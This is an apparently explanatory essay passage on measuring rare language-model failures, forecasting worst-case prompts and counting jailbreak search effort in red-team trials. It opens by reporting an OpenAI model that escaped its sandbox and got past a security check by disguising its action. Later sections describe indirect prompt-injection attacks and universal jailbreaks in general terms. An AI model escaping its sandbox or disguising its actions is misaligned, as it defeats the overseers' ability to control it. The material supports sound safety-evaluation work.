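This seems to have happened with OpenAI's long-running model, which escaped its sandbox in a way that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI, previous models that ran into the limits of a sandbox usually stopped and returned to the user. The new one often kept trying, and so reached situations that the others hadn't. In a second incident, a security check blocked one of its actions, and the model got past the check by disguising what it was doing. OpenAI says that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that check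 one action at a time can miss the problem.

These are a few incidents from limited use by staff, and OpenAI gives no failure rates. It also doesn't say whether deployment simulation was among the evaluations that missed them. But replaying the next step of an older model's session might not have reproduced the behaviour, because the new model's persistence appeared over many steps.

Once the incidents had happened, OpenAI could use replay, running the model again with new safeguards in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because its actions are random and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly.

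## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A developer learns fairly little about a logged prompt by replaying it once and getting an acceptable answer. The prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of producing a failure on any one try, could be one in a hundred or one in ten billion, and an acceptable answer is likely either way. But the developer can also sample many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. These methods can get more information from prompts that have never failed than the zero-failure bound does, because the bound uses only the number of passes.

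### What a passing prompt can still reveal

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. The corresponding shares were 1.0% and 27% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

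Another language model graded these answers, and it may have flagged some harmless ones. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. Still, repeated sampling clearly exposed failures that sampling one answer would have missed.

Suppose a model receives n prompts, and let p_i now stand for the elicitation probability of the i-th prompt (in the missing-mass formula it was the frequency of a failure class). The average of the p_i is the failure rate. The largest p_i is the worst-query risk. If the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is the aggregate risk:

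aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Two models can have the same failure rate but very different worst-query risks. The table compares two imaginary models that each receive a million prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | 1 in a million for every prompt | 100% for one prompt, zero for the rest |
| Failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
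| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 100% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

Model A very rarely gives a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, while Model B gives one only to a single rare prompt. Repeating an ordinary prompt a few million times would probably expose Model A's failure but never Model B's. Someone who knew Model B's bad prompt could make it fail on the first try.

A developer can find failures like Model A's sooner by sampling many answers to every logged prompt. But the developer must then generate and grade many more answers, and still learns nothing directly about prompts that aren't in the log.

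### Forecasting the worst prompt

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to forecast the worst-query risk of a large deployment from a much smaller test. They first measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Taking natural logarithms twice puts probabilities of very different sizes on a convenient scale. A riskier prompt has a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, and 50% has 0.4.

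They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. If S is the share of prompts that score above a given level, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

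forecast score = −(log n + b)/a

The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−score)).

If a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −4.6 and b = −16.1, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by 0.5.

| Number of prompts | Forecast highest score | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
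| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 million | −0.5 | 19% |

The test would probably have produced no failures if the developer had sampled one answer per prompt. But according to the forecast, a million prompts are likely to include one that fails about a fifth of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Anthropic expects a Gumbel distribution here partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main support for the line is how well it works in practice.

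### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents or techniques. For each topic, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the information. In most experiments, a failure meant the model produced one particular sentence chosen in advance. Anthropic could calculate the probability of that sentence exactly, without sampling any answers.

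When Anthropic used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

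A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value were 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts of aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test prompts. Some aggregate risks were high even though no single prompt was likely to cause a failure, as with Model A.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also much lower than the total probability of harmful answers, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Anthropic checked this with a smaller experiment that sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. An answer counted as a failure if it contained a keyword from the dangerous instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

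The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Anthropic also assumed that people seeking harmful information don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Past traffic may match deployment traffic reasonably well for ordinary chat over a few months. But a determined attacker does adapt, so the forecast measures the risk from many fixed attempts, not the effort a skilled attacker would need.

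The deployments in the experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of prompts, but extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would span more than six orders of magnitude. The experiments would not reveal a bend in the line beyond the range they tested.

### When the line points too low

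In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, using eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

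This test was harder than Anthropic's in one way, because it used 44 prompts, less than half the smallest number Anthropic used. It also concerned a single word, which may not make an answer harmful. Using more prompts did not always reduce the error. In a related experiment with one of the models, the forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect the overestimates arose because the scores levelled off near a maximum while the fitted line kept rising.

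A mathematical analysis shows that the forecast error has several sources. One is random noise, which on average makes a forecast based on ten scores too high. This may be why Anthropic's forecasts were more often too high than too low. Another is a bend in the line, which can cause an error in either direction. The most worrying is a rare kind of prompt missing from the test, because its absence always lowers the forecast.

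In the earlier example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a rare kind, such as requests in a particular code, on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 6.6%. But those 100,000 prompts would include about ten of the rare kind, so the true worst-query risk would be at least 50%. If ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones, a better line won't help, because the test doesn't contain the data needed to draw it.

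Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this effect in tests built for the purpose. In one, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. They didn't establish that a kind of prompt missing from the sample also caused the errors on WildChat.

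### Training a model to be easier to forecast

They address this by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and compare the forecast with the actual scores. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast error.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on a fixed split without guarding against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets a prompt influence training only when the resulting change would lower that prompt's risk.

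Training with this safeguard cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

The results on real prompts were weaker. After the first attempts on WildChat, the models answered most ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. With this version, the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

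A developer could use its logs for this training, since they contain far more prompts than any test. But Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of prompts that had also appeared in training, so the forecast may still not account for kinds of prompts that never appear in the logs.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a single prompt's elicitation probability can itself be expensive. If a harmful answer appears once in 100,000 tries, a developer needs ten million answers to see it about 100 times. Importance sampling reduces this cost by taking answers from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. For example:

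Real model: 1 answer in 100,000 is a failure. Weakened copy: 1 answer in 10 is a failure.

1,000 answers from the copy: 100 failures × (0.00001 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Each failure from the copy counts as only a ten-thousandth of a failure, because the real model is that much less likely to write it. In practice, the developer doesn't know the real failure rate in advance, but it can calculate how likely each model was to write each particular answer. The general estimate from k answers is

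estimate = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the real model / probability under the copy)

where the sum covers only the answers that are failures.

Angell and colleagues made the weakened copy by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern made the model less likely to refuse. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. With 500 answers, they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures 95% of the time.

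The same approach worked for flattery and made-up facts on prompts that didn't ask for anything harmful. It requires access to the model's internals, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside auditors usually can't.

Pernice and Aranguri instead blended the predictions of a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a copy modified to remove its ability to refuse. They blended the predictions for each token, starting near the unsafe copy and moving towards the original. The logarithm of the failure rate fell in a roughly straight line along the way, so they measured the rate where failures were common and extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

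They looked at harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to identify the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. They warn that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold for other models or behaviours.

### Checking whether a correction worked

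These methods could help a developer measure the effect of its own safety training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B to avoid certain security mistakes in code. In one example, the model had to write code that compared two secret values without its running time revealing anything about them. A sample of 2,000 answers from either the original or the trained model usually didn't contain the mistake, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Showing this directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

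ALE reverses the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities and exaggerates it until the failure becomes common. The researchers then grade about 1,000 answers and use the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the exaggeration decreases. From this they estimate the failure rates of the original and trained models.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. Some of the failure rates were as low as a few in 100,000. This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes measure a reduction in rare failures without the large sample needed to count them directly, although the experiments covered only one model, fixed prompts and fairly short pieces of code.

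The method works less well when a failure can take several forms. In one task, the weakened copy's failures included none of the failing programs that the trained model wrote in the direct count. Importance sampling's estimate for that task was nearly 80 times too low, while ALE's was about 30% too high. On other tasks, one ALE estimate was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. A weakened copy can therefore make failures look rarer than they are if it fails in different ways from the trained model.

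### From one prompt to all prompts

A developer can estimate how often a model fails on one prompt without knowing how often users will send prompts like it. Steering, blending and reversing the training all make rare answers more common for a prompt that someone has already chosen. These methods would quickly reveal the problem with Model A in the earlier table, but they would help with Model B only if the developer had already thought of the bad prompt.

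Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so even a very accurate estimate for one wording may be little help in predicting the chance for another. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

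Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among the rewordings fairly well. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. However, they split the rewordings at random, which presumably put versions of most requests in both sets. That makes their task easier than predicting the risk from requests the developer has never seen.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often rare prompts occur. The developer samples from a collection in which suspicious prompts are more common than in real traffic, then reduces the weight of each one in proportion to how overrepresented it is. Wu and Hilton used this approach in their 2024 work on small language models, where they could calculate the weights because the prompts came from artificial distributions with known probabilities.

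Nobody knows the exact probability that a user will send a particular long prompt. A developer could train a model of what users write and use its probabilities instead, which is close to what Angell and colleagues suggest for future work. But such a model would probably be least accurate for very unusual prompts, which are the ones that matter most for the estimate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by defining their own distribution of prompts. A formula turns random numbers into sequences of tokens, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary messages. Their method requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

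The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the most extreme answers. It makes variations on these prompts, accepts only the ones that are at least as extreme as the current cutoff, and repeats the process. Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous range. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers wanted to know how often an answer would reach 20,000 tokens. After three rounds, about a third of the prompts in the final set did this, so the estimated probability was

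0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

These figures don't show how often the models would ramble in ordinary use, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge. For other models, changing the formula that generated the prompts changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. The experiments also covered only overlong and repetitive answers, which are easy to rank from mild to extreme. Harmful answers may be harder to rank, because if every prompt in a search gets a refusal, the answers don't show which prompt came closest to succeeding. A developer could rank prompts by their elicitation probabilities instead, but would first have to estimate each probability.

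### Estimates that need no failing example

Wu and Hilton's study was part of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any prompt that causes it. Importance sampling can't do this, because its estimate is zero unless at least one sampled prompt causes a failure.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when a prompt has six unrelated features, each of which appears in one prompt in 100. The six appear together in one prompt in a trillion, or about once a year at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. A search could easily miss this combination, especially if any five of the features have no visible effect without the sixth. A researcher who understood how the model used the features could instead measure how often each one appears and multiply the six frequencies.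 If the features tended to occur together, this estimate would be too low.

Wu and Hilton tried a method called activation extrapolation. They ran a model on ordinary inputs, recorded the scores it gave to possible next tokens, and fitted a smooth distribution to those scores. They then used the distribution to estimate how often the unwanted token would get the highest score, even if it never did in the sample.

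If such estimates became reliable, a developer could train the model to lower its estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training, in which a developer searches for prompts that cause failures and trains the model on them. Training on user traffic also depends on examples, which users supply. Training to lower the estimate directly might correct a failure before anyone had triggered it.

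In Wu and Hilton's experiments, activation extrapolation did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. The models were small, and the task was only to estimate how often a single token would be the model's first choice. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would require new methods.

Later work has improved on importance sampling in some settings, but not in the way ARC had hoped. Pernice and Aranguri's blended models and Reichherzer and colleagues' reversed training both need a weakened model that fails on the prompt being studied. Anthropic's forecast is closer to ARC's aim, since it can predict a failure when no test prompt has produced one. But it relies on the riskiest test prompts resembling the even riskier ones in deployment, and Schwarzer and Niekum show how badly it can perform when they don't.

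Hilton's imaginary model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is an extreme case, because the elicitation probabilities of earlier prompts might contain no evidence of the change. To estimate the risk, a researcher would have to find the part of the model that checks the year and work out what it does.

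## What happens when people search for failures

Developers can also look for rare failures by paying people to cause them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a small scale in 2022. It measured how often its system failed on ordinary text and how long a person took to make it fail.

### Redwood's story experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that continued stories by one sentence. They trained a second model, a classifier, to block sentences in which a character was injured, and counted it as a failure when the classifier let one through.

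The first version of the classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction, which makes it a rough stand-in for a model that a developer has corrected only on user traffic. In a test on 100,033 new passages, it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. It missed so few partly because it blocked passages readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. They took 20 minutes on average to find one, or 13 minutes with a tool Redwood built for the purpose. The classifier missed about one in 1,200 injuries in ordinary text, so a contractor checking one injury a minute would have needed about 20 hours to find a miss that way.

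Redwood next used adversarial training. Over three rounds, it replaced about 19,000 of the ordinary passages with passages from the attacks. The total number of training examples stayed the same, so any improvement came from the kind of examples rather than the number.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
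| Average time to find a failure without the tool (95% range) | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool (95% range) | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after adversarial training, but the failure rate on ordinary text didn't change. The test on ordinary text had found only two misses before the training, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. A developer that looked only at this failure rate might have concluded that the training had no effect.

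The remaining failures also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When Redwood's researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the times in the table depend on who was searching. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its weaknesses were there before the training.

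This study tested a small classifier on one narrow task. Since then, AI companies have offered large prizes for attacks on commercial models, and people have spent thousands of hours trying to win them. Automated attackers have also improved. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to do the contractors' job, but developers now use automated attacks routinely.

### Why a low failure rate doesn't stop an attacker

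Suppose each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^m

The zero-failure calculation also gives an attacker's chance of success. If q is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300.

This formula doesn't include the failure rate for an ordinary prompt, because that rate is an average over everything users send, while q depends on which prompts the attacker chooses. For example, the developer that had repaired all but 50 of its 1,000 equally rare failure classes had a failure rate of 1 in 200,000, but someone who knew one of the 50 could make the model fail every time. The W-fold bound doesn't help either, because that person's prompts fall in the class ten million times as often as other people's.

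Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from refusals and later attempts may be better than earlier ones. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each refusal raises the next attempt's chance by 5% of its current value. The attacker then has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed the same.

Similar attempts tend to fail together. Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each. One of them has a method that works half the time, and the other 99 have nothing that works, so 0.5% of all attempts succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 39 people would succeed at least once. In this example only one does, unless that person shares the method.

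Search effort, the amount of work it takes to find a failure, is a more useful measure of protection against attackers than the failure rate. It can be counted in hours of expert time, attempts or money. Hours and money indicate who could carry out an attack, while the number of attempts indicates how much evidence the attacker would leave in the developer's logs.

The effort needed to find a failure depends on who is searching and what they have to find, so an effort figure, like a failure rate, means little on its own. Getting a model to be rude once is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests.

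### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and the company Gray Swan AI. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make agents built on 22 leading models break specific rules, for example by revealing confidential information or taking an unauthorised action.

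Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break rules, an average of 900 each. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 1 in 29. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of rule-breaking the organisers had targeted.

With one attack per target, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the targets. With ten attacks per target, most models broke them for close to 100%. If the ten attempts were independent, a model that failed 20% of the time on one attempt would fail at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, and a model with a 60% failure rate would almost always fail at least once, so the formula is a fair approximation here. The single-attack rates are much higher than 1 in 29, probably because the attacks had already done well in the competition.

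Participants succeeded more often with indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside material, such as a document, rather than through the user's message. A developer that screened only what users type would miss these attacks.

The competition is strong evidence that people could make 2025 agents misbehave with little effort, but weaker evidence about requests for help with biological weapons, which developers guard against much more heavily than most other requests.

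### Anthropic's trials with weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a version of Claude with extra classifiers that check the user's prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

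Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching for failures (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, nobody got more than six answers.

The rule of three can apply to hours as well as prompts. If every hour of searching had the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak, 4,720 hours without one would imply with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. But some people are much better at finding jailbreaks than others, so the figure applies at most to a similar group using similar methods.

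One participant did seem to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that a bug in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after a classifier flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have had the answers.

The system in this trial was a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic then built a more practical system and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts held out of the training data. The new system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 4,720 hours were spent on the prototype, so they are not evidence about the new system.

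*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trials of four later systems. Participants had to answer eight weapons questions. Anthropic called an attack high-risk if more than five of its answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The last column counts attacks that met that standard on all eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attempts per high-risk attack | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
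|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. The one for the next system took 100 hours.

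The production system has the best record, but this could be luck. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence of improvement is somewhat stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. However, Anthropic changed the prizes and the questions during this period, and the systems protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

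The trial of the production system also shows that the estimated time to find a high-risk attack depends on whose hours one counts. The person who found the attack took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736. Someone as good as that person might need only 30 hours to find the next one. An attacker who doesn't know whether they are that good should expect to need much longer, because no one else in the trial found a high-risk attack.

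No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A long search without success is therefore evidence only about attackers like those who took part, just as a clean sample of traffic is evidence only about prompts like those it contains.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker might therefore get past the safeguards and still receive poor instructions. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

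### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has tested safeguards for most of the large developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, but that some systems have become much harder to break.

The clearest example comes from two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took experts more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long.

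Someone could cite the same results as proof that safeguards don't work, because every system eventually failed, or as proof that they are improving quickly, because of the hours needed to break them. The hours are the better measure of progress, since it would still be true that every system failed if the next one took 1,000 hours to break. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI describes them only as two leading systems, so part of the difference in hours could reflect differences between developers.

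The time needed to break a model varies widely between developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, says that recent models from some developers take about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". He adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defences improved, so the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

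The time needed to find a jailbreak depends just as much on the type of harm. In one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Coverage can be uneven even within one type of harm, and UK AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer would be more likely to find these failures in its traffic than ones that require a jailbreak, because users can cause them by asking plainly.

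AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from the public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, even though more capable models might be expected to be harder to trick because they better understand what the user is trying to do. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences.

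Models with published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, remain easy to misuse. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the model's refusal training and turn off any classifiers around it. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Expert hours may become a less reliable measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For such attacks, computing costs and the number of attempts could matter more than expert time.

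A well-organised group could easily spend seven hours, but UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous help becomes easy to get and widely available, which gives other defences time to improve.

### OpenAI's 2026 models

Automated search has also become a large part of testing before release. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Human experts and external testers also searched for them.

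This measures how hard the defender searched. Estimating the effort an attacker would need would also require knowing how many jailbreaks the search found, how long each took to find, and whether OpenAI fixed them.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past refusal training fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get past Astra and between two and three to get past Sol. An attacker who learns from refusals might need fewer, and a response might not be useful to them even if the model doesn't refuse.

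OpenAI says that internal and external testing also found Astra significantly more robust than Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. The retests check that old fixes still work, so the new attacks are better evidence of how hard the remaining failures are to find.

### How much of the improvement came from user traffic

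Little of the robustness of Anthropic's classifiers comes from training on user traffic. To create the training data, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, which lists in plain language what the classifiers should allow and block. They used language models to write harmful and harmless examples from it, varied the examples by translating and rewording them, and generated more jailbreak attempts automatically. Contractors supplied more harmless examples, so that Anthropic didn't have to use real conversations from Claude users.

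Traffic was instead useful for checking how often the classifiers would interfere with ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat conversations to set their classifiers' sensitivity. They also ran the production system in the background on real Claude traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic needed to know this because a classifier that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like real traffic could improve future classifiers.

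Combining different safeguards also helped. Earlier software experiments had shown that separate safeguards add less protection when they fail on the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, including a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe's outputs matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers' outputs matched each other. The probe and a classifier also worked better together than either did alone. Anthropic had trained both on synthetic data.

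The increase in refusals from 14% to over 95% in the 2025 tests suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection against those jailbreaks. The 14% reflects all of the model's own safety training, whatever its source. Refusal training isn't always this weak, since Astra's 91.5% also measures the model's own refusals, although on different tests. OpenAI credits new training techniques for that result. The score doesn't show how much of the training data came from users, testers or other models.

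In UK AISI's comparison of harms within a single model, jailbreaks took five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harms. General safety training, including any training on traffic, should cover many kinds of harmful request, while developers aim their strongest extra safeguards at biology. The 10 minutes may therefore be roughly what general safety training achieves alone, and the extra safeguards may account for much of the increase to five hours. But UK AISI points out that a harm is easier to block when similar requests have few legitimate uses, so biology might have been somewhat harder to jailbreak even without the extra safeguards.

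AISI credits the overall improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Developers introduced these together, and AISI doesn't estimate how much each contributed. None of these trials isolated the effect of training on user traffic. To do that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they learned from user conversations, then have the same attackers test both with the classifiers switched off.

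Monitoring traffic can also make attacks harder, even if the developer hasn't seen the failure before. At the average pace in Anthropic's last trial, 30 hours of searching would produce about 3,400 attempts, and a developer could notice that many suspicious prompts from one account. UK AISI lists detecting and banning malicious users among the available safeguards, and OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Participants in an authorised trial presumably worry less about being banned, so their hours may understate the effort a real attacker would need. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, which would take more effort but make each account look more ordinary.

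## Retraining while the model is in use

The strongest theoretical case for training on user traffic is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which prompts will cause failures if it can correct the model soon after those prompts arrive. This argument can hold even if future prompts don't resemble past ones, but only if a few mistakes can't do much damage.

### The low-stakes argument

The argument comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to argue that a developer could keep an AI system honest by training it throughout its deployment. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can cause only a little damage.

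Suppose a model makes T decisions, one after another. For a chatbot, each answer is a decision. The damage per decision, ρ, is the most that one decision can cost compared with the best alternative, including any lasting consequences. The delay, k, is the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. Regret is how much worse the model does over all T decisions than an aligned model would have done. Christiano's goal is to keep regret within a constant multiple of

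ρ × k × √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per decision shrinks towards zero. With a hundred times as many decisions, it falls to a tenth of its previous value.

This kind of bound doesn't depend on where the prompts come from, because it compares two models on the same prompts. When a new kind of prompt becomes common, the model may do badly at first, but the developer trains on the new prompts and the model catches up. The mistakes it makes in the meantime count towards the regret. However, some single model must handle both the old and the new prompts well, and the developer must grade the answers correctly.

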